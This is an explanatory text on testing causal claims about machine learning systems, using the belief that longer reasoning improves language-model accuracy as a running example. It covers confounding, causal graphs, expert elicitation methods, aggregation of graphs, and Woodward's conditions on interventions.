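# Testing Expert Causal Beliefs About Machine Learning Systems

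## What a causal claim about a machine learning system says

A causal claim about a machine learning system is a claim that changing one thing in the system, or in how people use it, would change something else. Engineers and researchers often make such claims, for example that a certain kind of training data makes a model misbehave, that a component inside a network computes a particular quantity, or that a different prompt would raise the score. An expert causal belief is a causal claim believed by someone who knows the system. Some of these beliefs rest on careful experiments and others on lore, and it is often hard to tell which from how people state them.

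The tools for stating and testing causal claims are older than machine learning systems. Sewall Wright drew path diagrams of causes in 1921, and in 1923 Jerzy Neyman defined the effect of a treatment by comparing the outcomes that the same unit would have with and without it. From the 1980s, the statistician James Robins and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, among others, worked out when we can learn the effect of an action from data. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026) compare these traditions and show how far each translates into the others.

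This section uses one example throughout, the belief that longer written reasoning makes a language model more accurate. A language model is a program that continues text, and recent ones generate intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), before the answer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call the idea that longer reasoning helps a "popular belief" and trace it to experiments in which adding the word "Wait" kept a model reasoning and raised its scores.

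The belief is about what would happen if somebody made the reasoning longer and left the question unchanged. It is not a claim that long reasoning and right answers occur together, and in raw records they often don't. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025), a study of ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, explains that such records mislead because harder questions may need longer reasoning and also get fewer right answers. Length and error can therefore be correlated even if length does no harm.

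An invented example shows how far an observed difference in accuracy can be from the causal effect of reasoning length. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that long reasoning raises the model's accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 30% to 45% on hard ones. Suppose also that the model uses long reasoning on 10% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones. Then 90% of the answers with long reasoning are to hard questions, and accuracy among them is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 45 = 50%. Accuracy among the answers with short reasoning is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84%. An analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that long reasoning lowers accuracy by 34 points. But forcing long reasoning on every question would give 70% accuracy and forcing short reasoning would give 60%, so long reasoning raises accuracy by ten points.

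### The example as a graph

A causal graph shows the assumptions behind that calculation. Its variables are joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it affects directly. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, so the graph is also called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). The example needs three variables: the difficulty of the question (D), the length of the reasoning (L), and whether the answer is right (Y). The average of Y is the accuracy.

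- D → L
- D → Y
- L → Y

Difficulty is a confounder here because it is a common cause of length, the supposed cause, and accuracy, the supposed effect. If the question is instead how difficulty affects accuracy, length is a mediator, because part of that effect may run through it (D → L → Y). Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator therefore depends on the effect in question. Wang and colleagues use the same triangle for a job-training scheme, where education and motivation influence both who enrols and who finds work.

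A structural causal model adds a function for each variable:

D = f_D(U_D)

L = f_L(D, U_L)

Y = f_Y(D, L, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything outside the model, such as which question happened to come up and the random draws a language model uses to pick its next token. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) also includes a probability distribution over these factors in its formal definition. Nobody has to know the functions. The graph records only which variables go into each function, which is usually as much as an expert can supply.

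An intervention sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. Pearl's notation for fixing the length at 4,000 tokens is do(L = 4000). In the equations, this means striking out the line for L, writing L = 4000 in its place and leaving the other two lines as they were. In the graph it removes the arrow from D to L, and with it the confounding. The two comparisons in the invented example then differ by a single term:

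P(Y | L = l) = Σ_d P(d | l) P(Y | l, d)

P(Y | do(L = l)) = Σ_d P(d) P(Y | l, d)

The upper line weights each difficulty by how common it is among answers of that length. The lower line weights it by how common it is among all questions, which gives the 70% and the 60%.

"More accurate" is still imprecise. An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to measure, including the population and the intervention. In the example, it might be the difference in accuracy between do(L = 4000) and do(L = 1000) for a named model, averaged over a named set of questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to fix the estimand before they collect data, because otherwise they can switch to whichever quantity gave a good result.

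Whether longer reasoning improves accuracy depends on which lengths are compared. In one of the settings that Ghosal and colleagues tested, increasing the average reasoning length from 385 tokens to 1,100 raised accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3%, but increasing it further to 15,980 lowered accuracy to 70.3%. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) controlled length by adding "Wait" when a model tried to stop early and cutting it off at the limit. On 60 competition problems, one model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. That last drop is about half a problem, so the results are better evidence of a levelling-off than of a decline. On another set of problems, graded by difficulty, the best length ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest, so an average over questions of mixed difficulty may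 not describe any of them well.

All this assumes that f_Y stays the same whether the length arises naturally or is forced. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption does not always hold in real systems. It may fail here because "Wait" lengthens the text but may also trigger second-guessing that extra length alone would not. The philosopher James Woodward's conditions on interventions, discussed later, address this kind of problem. Zhou and colleagues tried to rule it out by looking at answers that ran long without forcing. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, these were right 47.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the forced ones. This match offers only limited reassurance, because answers that run long by themselves probably come from harder questions, which would reintroduce the original confounding.

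### Why leaving out an arrow is the bolder move

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one, as Bollen and Pearl (2012) explain in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*. An arrow from length to accuracy rules out only an effect of zero and allows an effect of any other size, helpful or harmful. Bollen and Pearl call this a weak assumption. Omitting the arrow is a strong assumption because it fixes the direct effect at exactly zero, so a dependable direct effect of either sign would refute it. The belief in the example lies between the two, since it specifies the effect's sign but not its size.

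The triangle has an arrow between every pair of variables, so no records of D, L and Y could contradict it. Its strong assumptions are about what it leaves out, above all that length and accuracy have no further common cause.

Feng and colleagues provide a possible second confounder, which is wrong turns in the reasoning. They generated 16 reasoning traces for each question and compared traces only with others for the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. For most models, shorter traces were still more often right. But an early wrong turn could both lengthen a trace and spoil its answer. To test this, they took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, removed an abandoned approach, and let the model continue from there. For DeepSeek R1, removing the first failed approach raised the success rate from 20.9% to 29.4%, and removing the last raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. Wrong turns therefore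 seem to affect accuracy, although removing them also shortens the text, so the experiment does not isolate their effect perfectly. If wrong turns also lengthen the reasoning, they are a confounder. If longer reasoning instead creates more chances for wrong turns, they are a mediator, and part of how length reduces accuracy. The experiment alone cannot show which is the case.

Even the arrow from difficulty to length is open to dispute. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) examines whether the length of the reasoning reflects the difficulty of the problem and concludes that the commonly assumed link is misleading. If there were no such arrow for some model, difficulty would not confound anything, and the raw comparison of long and short answers would be much better evidence than it is in the invented example.

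### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactual, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining. In the example, an association question is whether answers with long reasoning are right more often than answers with short reasoning. An intervention question is whether the model would get more of these questions right if we made it reason for 4,000 tokens. A counterfactual question is about a single case that has already happened, such as whether the model, having stopped after 500 tokens and got a question wrong, would have got it right with 4,000.

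Researchers easily move from one level to another. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes an "effect of reasoning length on accuracy" that appears mainly on questions a model solves some of the time, where accuracy peaks at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers. The finding is useful, but it belongs at the level of association because it comes from sorting answers by the length they happened to have, without anyone setting that length.

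Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the same slippage in research on the internals of language models, and illustrate the levels with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If an analyst can predict refusal from the network's internal values, those values contain information about refusal. If changing the values changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with.

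The difference between an intervention and a counterfactual is harder to see, and Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a borrowed example. Someone offers you $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly. You say heads and lose. On average, saying tails instead of heads makes no difference to your winnings. But given that you said heads and lost, saying tails would have won you $10,000. Similarly, longer reasoning could have an average effect of zero even if it corrects many answers and ruins as many others.

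An experimenter can never see both outcomes for a patient or a job-seeker, but can for a language model that runs without random sampling, by asking it the same question twice with different length limits. Zhou and colleagues did this and counted the answers that switched between right and wrong. The design is better than the counts, which do not fit the accuracy figures. Beyond 12,000 tokens, they counted 24 switches to right and 79 to wrong, which would mean 55 fewer correct answers, but only about 33 answers were correct at that point.

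Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never, in a precise mathematical sense, settle questions at a higher level. More data of the same kind do not help, but assumptions from outside the data can. A causal graph is one way to write down such assumptions, and Pearl's do-calculus provides rules for deriving the effect of an intervention from the graph and the data.

### Where people look for causes, and what they can change there

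In causal beliefs about machine learning systems, the cause is in training, the inputs, the network's internal activations, or deployment. The cause in the example could be in any of these, and the claim would be different in each case.

A belief about training might be that rewarding long reasoning produces a more accurate model. Testing it requires training at least two models that differ only in the reward. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats choices such as the mixture of training data as interventions in this sense. Training interventions are the most expensive on the list. A laboratory can afford to fine-tune a small model many times, but it is unlikely to repeat its largest training run to test a belief, and a result from the small model may not carry over to the large one.

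Inputs are far easier to change. Anyone who can query a model can reword a prompt or ask for a longer explanation, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. The editing experiment by Feng and colleagues used 11,520 continuations. Written reasoning is a borderline case, because *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) counts it among a model's intermediate computations, but each token also becomes input for the next. Changing it requires access that some companies do not give.

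Activations are the values that a network computes internally while it processes an input. A causal belief about them might be that some pattern of activations controls how long the model keeps reasoning. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", whereas they cannot set those of the weather, a brain or an economy at will. With an open model, one whose weights anybody can download, do(X = x) takes a few lines of code, so the experimenter can carry out the intervention instead of inferring its effects from records. It is still difficult to know what the altered numbers stand for, and Joshi and colleagues add that running many such changes and having people label the results is costly.

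Causal claims about deployed systems are about people as well as software. One such claim is that giving programmers a model that reasons for longer improves their work. A company can easily assign versions to its users at random, while an outsider has to recruit participants and wait for results. People also don't always use what they are offered, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* separates the effect of offering access from the effect on those who use it.

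Companies also keep logs of which model handled each request and how it turned out, and using these logs costs nothing extra. Suppose a router, the component that picks a model for each request, sends the hard requests to the model that reasons longest. The logs will then show the same pattern as the invented example, 84% for short reasoning and 50% for long, whatever effect reasoning length has. Anyone who can rerun the requests with the router switched off should do so. People outside the company can't, and neither can people asking about a training run that is too expensive to repeat. They have to work from records and a graph supplied by people who know the system.

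## Eliciting a causal graph from experts

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs in a form that other people can compare and check. For causal beliefs, this form is usually a causal graph, which a facilitator builds from many short questions about pairs of variables. Researchers have tried this with food-policy advocates, volunteers judging a medical network, and members of the public explaining how a lamp works. No published study seems to have elicited causal graphs of a machine learning system from its developers, so the evidence on which methods work comes from other fields.

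### The procedure

A facilitator first has to decide whom to ask. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026), Lin, Wei and colleagues imagine a lung specialist who knows a lot about smoking and symptoms but nothing about infections caught abroad, and a general practitioner who will answer every question, but less reliably. They also asked 20 people to judge pairs of variables from *Asia*, a standard test network about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. The strength of the answers varied widely between people and between questions. A single reliability score for each expert would therefore hide how much their answers vary by question. An engineer who trained a model and an analyst who reads its logs may each know of arrows that the other does not.

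The group then has to agree on the variables. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, use meetings about food insecurity in the United States to show why this choice matters. One variable for government benefits is enough if the policy under discussion would raise them all together, but school meals need their own variable if the policy would change only them. By the same rule, a team that can alter both the limit on reasoning length and the training reward for reasoning length needs a variable for each. Wilkerson and Smith also warn that expert groups tend to list what is already measured and leave out the underlying drivers. The group should also agree on the level of description, such as individual answers or averages, because the causes of length may differ between them.

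Next, the facilitator asks each expert in private about each possible arrow. For each one, the facilitator describes a change and asks about its effect, for example, "If somebody doubled the length of the reasoning without changing the question, would the share of correct answers change?" Ten variables give 90 such questions, counting both directions, but some can be skipped because a later variable can't affect an earlier one.

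Asking each expert in private keeps them from influencing each other's answers. If three experts are each right about an arrow 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them repeat what the most senior one said, the majority is right only 70% of the time, yet it looks more certain because it is unanimous. Asking in private can't remove errors that all the experts picked up from the same paper, so it also helps to ask where each belief came from.

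An expert who says that one variable affects another may be describing an indirect effect. For example, if longer reasoning lowers accuracy only by creating more wrong turns, the graph should have no direct arrow from length to accuracy. To check this, the interviewer can ask whether length would still affect accuracy if the number of wrong turns stayed the same.

Experts need separate questions about missing arrows, because omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, and experts rarely read a gap in a drawing as a claim. Wilkerson and Smith turn each gap into a plain-language question, such as whether we can learn anything about a neighbourhood's level of government benefits from its disposable income. An expert who hears this may realise that income determines who is eligible, and add the missing arrow.

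Experts should give a degree of confidence with each answer, and "I don't know" should be kept distinct from "no effect". In *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Björkman, Loría and colleagues (2026) have the expert give a probability for each arrow. A probability of 0 bans an arrow and 1 requires it. A ban suits cases such as an arrow from a biomarker to a patient's age, since the biomarker cannot cause the age. But an expert who uses 0 to mean "I doubt it" removes the arrow permanently, even if later data support it.

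The facilitator also has to ask about common causes that are not on the list. An expert may know that two variables move together and draw an arrow because the graph has no other way to show it. In *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs*, Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva and colleagues (2023) therefore let experts answer that a hidden common cause explains the link, as well as choosing either direction or "no relation". This makes the search harder. They estimate that six variables allow about 3.8 million causal graphs without hidden causes and about 130 million when hidden causes are allowed.

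The experts see one another's answers only after each has answered in private. *BARD* (2020) describes an online version of the Delphi method, in which people contribute anonymously, see what the others wrote and revise. A facilitator guides the group as it builds a causal network in steps and then writes a report. Discussion is most useful for the pairs of variables on which answers differ. Some disagreements disappear when the experts learn that they defined a variable differently, for example if one took "length" to mean the token limit and another the number of tokens used. After the discussion, the experts answer again in private.

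The facilitator records any remaining disagreement and the reasons on each side. Pressing for consensus would hide which arrows most need testing.

Sometimes a single expert describes a loop. In the food example, poor health reduces income, low income makes food insecure, and food insecurity harms health. Wilkerson and Smith consider ignoring one of the links, using a kind of graph that permits loops, or giving each variable a date. The last option often works for language models. Wrong turns in the first thousand tokens may lengthen the reasoning, and the extra length may allow more wrong turns later. The graph has no loop because the early and later wrong turns are separate variables.

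### Words, drawings, lists and numbers

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) sorts elicitation methods into those that use words, pictures and numbers. Free description is closest to how people talk about causes, and it is a good way to find out which variables they have in mind. It is a poor way to find out how they connect those variables, because somebody has to turn the description into a graph and coders often disagree. In one study the paper reviews, by Andre and colleagues, people explained why inflation had risen, and two assistants coded each explanation as a graph. When one coder saw a link, the other saw it 77% of the time. They produced the same whole graph for 51% of the explanations. When one coder's graph contained an indirect effect, the other produced the same graph only 21% of the time.

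Drawing is fast and gives a graph directly, but an analyst may misread what people mean by their arrows. In another experiment that the review covers, Ambuehl and Huang let people interact with three two-valued variables for 100 rounds, then collected their beliefs through drawings and through numerical questions about how likely each outcome would be, including after an intervention. The numerical answers predicted people's later choices well, but the drawings predicted neither those choices nor the numerical answers.

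The most direct comparison of accuracy is *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* (2025). Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues asked members of the public about household objects. One group drew arrows between the parts. The other answered questions such as whether a lightbulb would still give light if somebody removed the outlet, and the researchers built the graph from the answers. They compared both sets of graphs with one they had agreed on themselves and checked against expert knowledge.

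| | Drawing | Intervention questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four lamps, 4 to 6 parts: true arrows found | 54% | 75% |
| Four lamps: absent arrows wrongly included | 12% | 18% |
| Ten objects, 5 to 12 parts: true arrows found | 29% | 54% |
| Ten objects: absent arrows wrongly included | 9% | 23% |

The analysis included 195 participants in the first experiment and 233 in the second. Intervention questions found more of the true arrows but also produced more false ones. To find out whether people were discriminating better or just saying yes more often, Tatlidil and colleagues used d′, a measure that rises with true arrows found and falls with false ones. It was higher for the intervention questions, at 2.14 versus 1.46 for the lamps and 0.92 versus 0.67 for the other objects. But in the second experiment, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten objects when each was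 tested individually.

A method with a higher d′ can produce a graph with more false arrows. If 15 of 90 possible arrows are true, the rates from the second experiment would give about 8 true and 17 false arrows with intervention questions, compared with 4 true and 7 false with drawing. The longer list is still the better starting point, because leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including an extra one, but someone has to prune it afterwards.

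Tatlidil and colleagues suspect that the questions helped more by making people consider every pair than by mentioning interventions, but their design can't separate the two explanations. When the answers implied a chain from A through B to C, the researchers also generally deleted any direct arrow from A to C, since no part of these objects was both a direct and an indirect cause of the same thing. This shortcut would fail for many machine learning systems, where reasoning length, for example, could easily be both. Ambuehl and colleagues call the study's identifying assumptions "extremely strong", although they mention a 2003 study of social psychology by Green and colleagues with similar results.

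Numerical estimates give the most information but take the longest to collect. They also don't require assuming that a person's beliefs form a causal graph. Ambuehl and Huang tested that assumption and found that people's numerical answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of graphs than random answers were, though a good part of the variation remained unexplained. A team with limited time can reasonably use free description to find the variables, intervention questions to find the arrows, and a drawing at the end so that the experts can object to it. Numerical estimates are worth the effort only for the few arrows that a decision depends on.

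### Answers as fallible evidence

An expert's answer is evidence about an arrow, and like other evidence it can mislead. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible graph, from data or from earlier opinion, and adjust it after every answer:

new probability of a graph ∝ old probability × P(answer | graph)

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. The last term is the chance that the expert would give this answer if the graph were true, so it expresses how reliable the expert is.

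We don't know whether wrong turns (W) lengthen the reasoning (L) or longer reasoning creates wrong turns. Suppose we start with a probability of 40% for W → L, 30% for L → W and 30% for no direct arrow, and an expert says W → L. The expert is right 70% of the time and gives each of the two wrong answers 15% of the time.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of this answer | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
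| W → L | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.280 | 76% |
| L → W | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 12% |
| No direct arrow | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 12% |

The products add up to 0.37, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If a second expert, equally reliable and independent, says L → W, the probabilities become 52%, 39% and 8%. They don't return to their starting values when the experts disagree about the arrow's direction, because both answers are evidence against there being no arrow.

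The same arithmetic can choose the next question. Expected information gain is the amount by which an answer should reduce our uncertainty about the graph, on average, before we know what the answer will be:

gain = H(answer) − average over graphs of H(answer | graph)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. The subtraction removes the unpredictability that comes from the expert's own errors. Before anyone had answered the question about wrong turns, the gain was 1.58 − 1.18 = 0.40 bits. For a pair on which we were already 95% sure, with the remaining 5% split evenly, the gain from the same expert's answer would be 0.06 bits. If the expert would only be guessing, the gain is zero, however uncertain we are about the arrow.

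Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, apply this to whole graphs. They start with hundreds or thousands of candidate graphs that fit some recorded data, ask the expert about the pair of variables with the largest expected gain, and reweight all the candidates after the answer. They model the expert as first noticing an arrow, with a probability that rises with the arrow's strength, and then picking a direction.

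All tests of the method used simulated experts. In the synthetic test, the true graph had 20 variables, the starting candidates were corrupted copies of it, and the simulated expert answered from the true graph. Choosing questions by expected gain reduced uncertainty and wrong arrows faster than choosing them at random or asking about the most uncertain arrow. The run lasted 190 questions, equal to the number of pairs among 20 variables. The probability of an arrow is 0.5 in the main text but 0.25 in the appendix.

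The protein test used 853 measurements of 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells. The expert's answers came from a published network with 17 arrows, which was also the standard for scoring them. The candidate graphs started with an average of about 28.8 wrong arrows, counting missing, extra and reversed ones.

| Questions asked | Largest expected gain | Most uncertain arrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
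| 10 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| 40 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 17.3 |

Choosing questions carefully helped most around the twentieth question. By the fortieth, its lead over random questions was only about two arrows, although results varied by about three between runs. The final error is also large for a test with only 55 pairs and an expert who knew the reference network, since a graph with no arrows would have had an error of 17. The graphs were better than that comparison suggests, because a separate score for correctly directed arrows rose from about 0.22 to 0.60. That score runs from 0 to 1, and an empty graph gets 0. Still, the method was slow to incorporate the expert's answers, perhaps because it used only 500 candidate graphs.

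For the gene test, Bonilla and colleagues took 50 genes from a human leukaemia cell line and allowed 200 questions. The simulated expert answered from real experiments that disturbed one gene at a time. All the methods got slightly worse at first. After about 100 questions, choosing questions by expected gain was clearly best, while asking about the most uncertain arrow made results worse as the questions went on. The experiments record indirect effects as well as direct ones, so the test measured how well the methods found which genes influence which, not whether they recovered a causal graph.

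How well this works with people depends on the kinds of errors they make. Bonilla and colleagues varied the simulated expert, for instance by reversing 15% of the directions, and the method stayed at least competitive. But the simulated errors were mild. By their formula, the "very noisy" expert detects an arrow of typical strength about 91% of the time, and the "extremely noisy" one about 76%. The members of the public in the household-object experiments found between 29% and 75% of the true arrows.

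Bonilla and colleagues also prove that the probabilities converge on the true graph, as far as the data and answers can distinguish it, if the expert is always more likely to give the right answer than any other and is asked about each uncertain pair indefinitely. The proof treats each repeated answer as new evidence, but a person who is asked the same question again will usually give the same answer, so the practical equivalent is to ask someone else.

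Björkman and colleagues use expected gain in a similar way and let different graphs hold for different parts of the data, which would suit a belief that is true for one family of models and false for another. Bazaluk and colleagues questioned simulated people and language models, and report accurate graphs after fewer than four answers.

### Combining several experts' graphs

The obvious way to combine graphs is to vote on each arrow. The result may not be a causal graph at all, even if every expert supplied a proper one. Suppose three experts disagree about wrong turns (W), rechecking of earlier steps (R) and length (L):

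- Expert 1 believes W → R → L. Wrong turns set off rechecks, which lengthen the reasoning.
- Expert 2 believes R → L → W. Rechecks lengthen the reasoning, and length gives more room for wrong turns.
- Expert 3 believes L → W → R. Length gives room for wrong turns, which set off rechecks.

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W → R | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| R → L | yes | yes | no | 2 |
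| L → W | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Each arrow wins by two votes to one, and together the arrows form the loop W → R → L → W, even though none of the experts believes in a loop. This is the causal version of Condorcet's paradox, in which different majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A cleverer voting rule will not remove the problem in general. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) adapted a classic impossibility theorem about group decisions to causal graphs. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) sets out the conditions: the rule should accept any loop-free graphs from the experts, decide each arrow only by what the experts think of that arrow, without favouring yes or no, and not simply copy one expert. No rule that always returns a loop-free graph can meet all these conditions. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) proves a more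 general result of the same kind.

One condition has to be dropped, and the easiest is the requirement to decide each arrow separately. A facilitator can keep the three graphs whole and give each a probability, which avoids loops and keeps the disagreement visible. With equal weights, each arrow in the example has a probability of two thirds. A facilitator can also ask about causal order instead of single arrows, which Lin and colleagues expect to cope better with experts' mistakes, though with less detail about direct effects. They also describe models that use all the answers together to estimate how hard each question was and how good each expert is.

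Experts sometimes seem to disagree only because they have studied different parts of a system. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) develops rules for merging compatible models from people who focus on different areas. *Expert Graphs* (2021) shows that a cycle of preferences can appear even when every expert is perfectly informed about the part they have studied. The three experts above might each have watched a different stage of the reasoning, in which case specifying the time each variable refers to would reconcile their accounts.

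### Language models as stand-in experts

A language model can easily answer ninety questions that a person would find tedious, so researchers have begun to put such questions to models. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) had one model propose causal links among variables in a data set about sleep and health and a second model review them. They used versions of GPT-4o and Claude that are now long out of date. The reviewer confirmed 10 of the 12 links, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it had seen the proposals and there was no true graph to compare them with. The graph's predictions were also less uncertain than those of graphs from people or statistical methods, but a wrong graph can make confident predictions. The more useful output may have been a list of possible common causes missing from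 the data, such as depression and income.

When a true graph does exist, a language model may have seen it in training. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked GPT-5-nano to write out the arrows of five test networks, given only the networks' names. The model reproduced *Asia* almost perfectly and showed little or no memory of the other four. *DMCD* (2026), which has a language model draft a graph from descriptions of the variables, reports no sign that memorisation explained its results. So memorisation seems to depend on how famous the network is, and *Asia* is a poor test for any language model.

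The graph used as the standard can itself be doubtful. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tests models on single arrows from six published graphs and cautions that those graphs may reflect their makers' choices about detail. An arrow scored as false may therefore be defensible.

Lin and colleagues recommend treating language models as imperfect experts whose answers supplement those of people. Beliefs about machine learning call for extra care because a model trained on the field's papers and forums will have learned that longer reasoning is supposed to help. It may then agree with a human expert only because both learned from the same sources. It is safer to use the model to suggest variables, common causes and objections than to count it as another vote.

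### Where AI researchers disagreed

The closest thing to eliciting AI experts' causal beliefs is a set of 25 interviews from 2019 and early 2020 about the limits of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). The interviewer spoke to researchers in machine learning, computer science, cognitive psychology, philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience for 30 to 60 minutes each. Each considered whether deep learning could lead to systems that match average adults on the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Together they named 40 limitations of deep learning.

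To find out why the experts disagreed, the interviewer looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both raised in support of opposite conclusions. The five issues were abstraction, generalisation, explanatory causal models, whether planning would emerge from complex training environments, and whether learning requires intervening in the real world. The interviewer did not ask for graphs or for the probability of particular arrows, but the answers still revealed causal beliefs. Optimists tended to believe that more data and computing power would produce new skills, while pessimists thought that essential insights were missing. The two groups therefore disagreed about what would happen if somebody made the networks larger and changed nothing else.

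Later models have overcome much of the list of limitations, which included trouble forming grammatical sentences. The sample also leaned towards people who already knew the debate, and one person did all the interviewing and coding, so the 25 interviews don't show how common any view was. The method for locating disagreements is still useful to a facilitator whose experts still disagree after answering twice. The interviewer also noticed that people seemed to mean different things by "abstraction" and "generalisation". An optimist who says that networks form abstractions and a pessimist who denies it might therefore expect the same result from any possible experiment.

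## Stating a belief so that an intervention could refute it

Two experts disagree about a cause only if they expect some experiment to come out differently, so the statement of a causal belief needs to name that experiment. The philosopher James Woodward defines causation in terms of such experiments. In the simplest form of his account, X causes Y if, in some background conditions, some possible intervention on X would change Y. A barometer's reading is correlated with storms because both depend on air pressure, but the reading does not cause storms, since turning the dial does not bring one on.

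The word "some" makes this definition easy to satisfy and hard to refute. If longer reasoning doesn't help one model, a believer can always point to another model or a different length. An experiment can refute the belief only if the believer specifies the intervention and the conditions.

### Four conditions on an intervention

Suppose an experimenter does something, I, to change X and find out whether X causes Y. Woodward gives four conditions for I in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*:

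1. I is the only cause of X during the experiment, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is also a cause of I.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

If condition 1 fails, the experimenter has not set the cause. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), prompts that asked for 256 tokens of reasoning produced 433 on average, and generous budgets went partly unused. The problem still largely determined the length. Accuracy hardly moved (between 94.0% and 97.3% for one model), but we can learn little from this about the effect of length because the requests did not control it. Condition 1 can be relaxed to allow a "soft" intervention, which adds to X without cutting off its usual causes, as when researchers give people random amounts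 of extra income. Adding the same number of tokens to whatever length a question produces would also be a soft intervention.

The usual example for condition 2 is a placebo effect. Patients who take a useless drug recover faster because somebody is treating them, and people credit the drug. A prompt to "think long and carefully" has the same weakness if it makes the model more careful as well as wordier.

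Condition 3 fails if the experimenter checks the air pressure and then sets the barometer dial to match. The dial will then predict storms even though a person set it. An engineer who allows more reasoning on questions that look hard makes the same mistake. Tossing a coin to decide how much reasoning to allow on each question would avoid it.

Coincidence can also violate condition 4, for example if an engineer raises the token limit in the same week that the supplier updates the model. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, rejects the principle that every correlation has a causal explanation, so he rules out such accidental correlations separately.

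Whether an intervention meets the conditions depends on the outcome being studied. Appending "Wait" may be a sound way to learn how length affects the cost of an answer but a poor way to learn how it affects accuracy. The conditions don't require a human to intervene, so a natural process can qualify, and the intervention need not be practical. We can say that the moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon, because we can use physics to work out what would happen if its pull changed. A claim about the largest training runs can also be true or false even if nobody will ever pay to repeat one.

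### How this differs from Pearl's do-operator

Pearl's do(X = x) is a change to a model, so by definition it affects other variables only through X. This is useful for calculation, but it gives an experimenter no way to judge whether appending "Wait" counts as do(L = 4000). Woodward's conditions apply to the actual process that changes X.

An equation lets us set a variable to almost anything, even when we don't know what the change would involve. In a model where an animal's kind determines whether it is warm-blooded, switching the variable from "lizard" to "kitten" changes the outcome, yet we have no clear idea of what it would be to turn a lizard into a kitten. This is a difficulty for some philosophers, who think that setting the variable is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes Alexander Reutlinger's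 argument that we can imagine the change as a small miracle and do without the four conditions. The belief that a model reasons at length because it is a DeepSeek model is similarly unclear about what to change. It becomes testable if the expert names something a developer could change, such as the training reward.

Critics also object that Woodward's account is circular, since it defines causes by interventions and interventions by causes. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything else, but he replies that we can check whether I is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. We need to know how I works and what else affects Y. For example, we can verify that a coin toss decided the token limit without knowing whether length matters. Baumgartner notes in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that Michael Strevens and others remain unconvinced. The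 reply seems good enough for an experimenter, but testing one causal claim still means assuming others, and the experimenter should write those down too.

### Total and direct effects, and how far they hold

Suppose longer reasoning adds four points of accuracy by giving the model room to calculate, but removes four points by creating wrong turns. No intervention on length alone would then change accuracy, so length is not a *total cause* of accuracy. It is still a *direct cause*, because accuracy would change if we held the number of wrong turns fixed by a separate intervention and then changed the length. It is also a *contributing cause* through wrong turns, meaning that it acts along a chain of direct causes and makes a difference when we hold everything off that chain fixed. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If we added "amount of calculation", length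 might no longer be a direct cause. An expert who says "length matters" should therefore say which kind of cause they mean.

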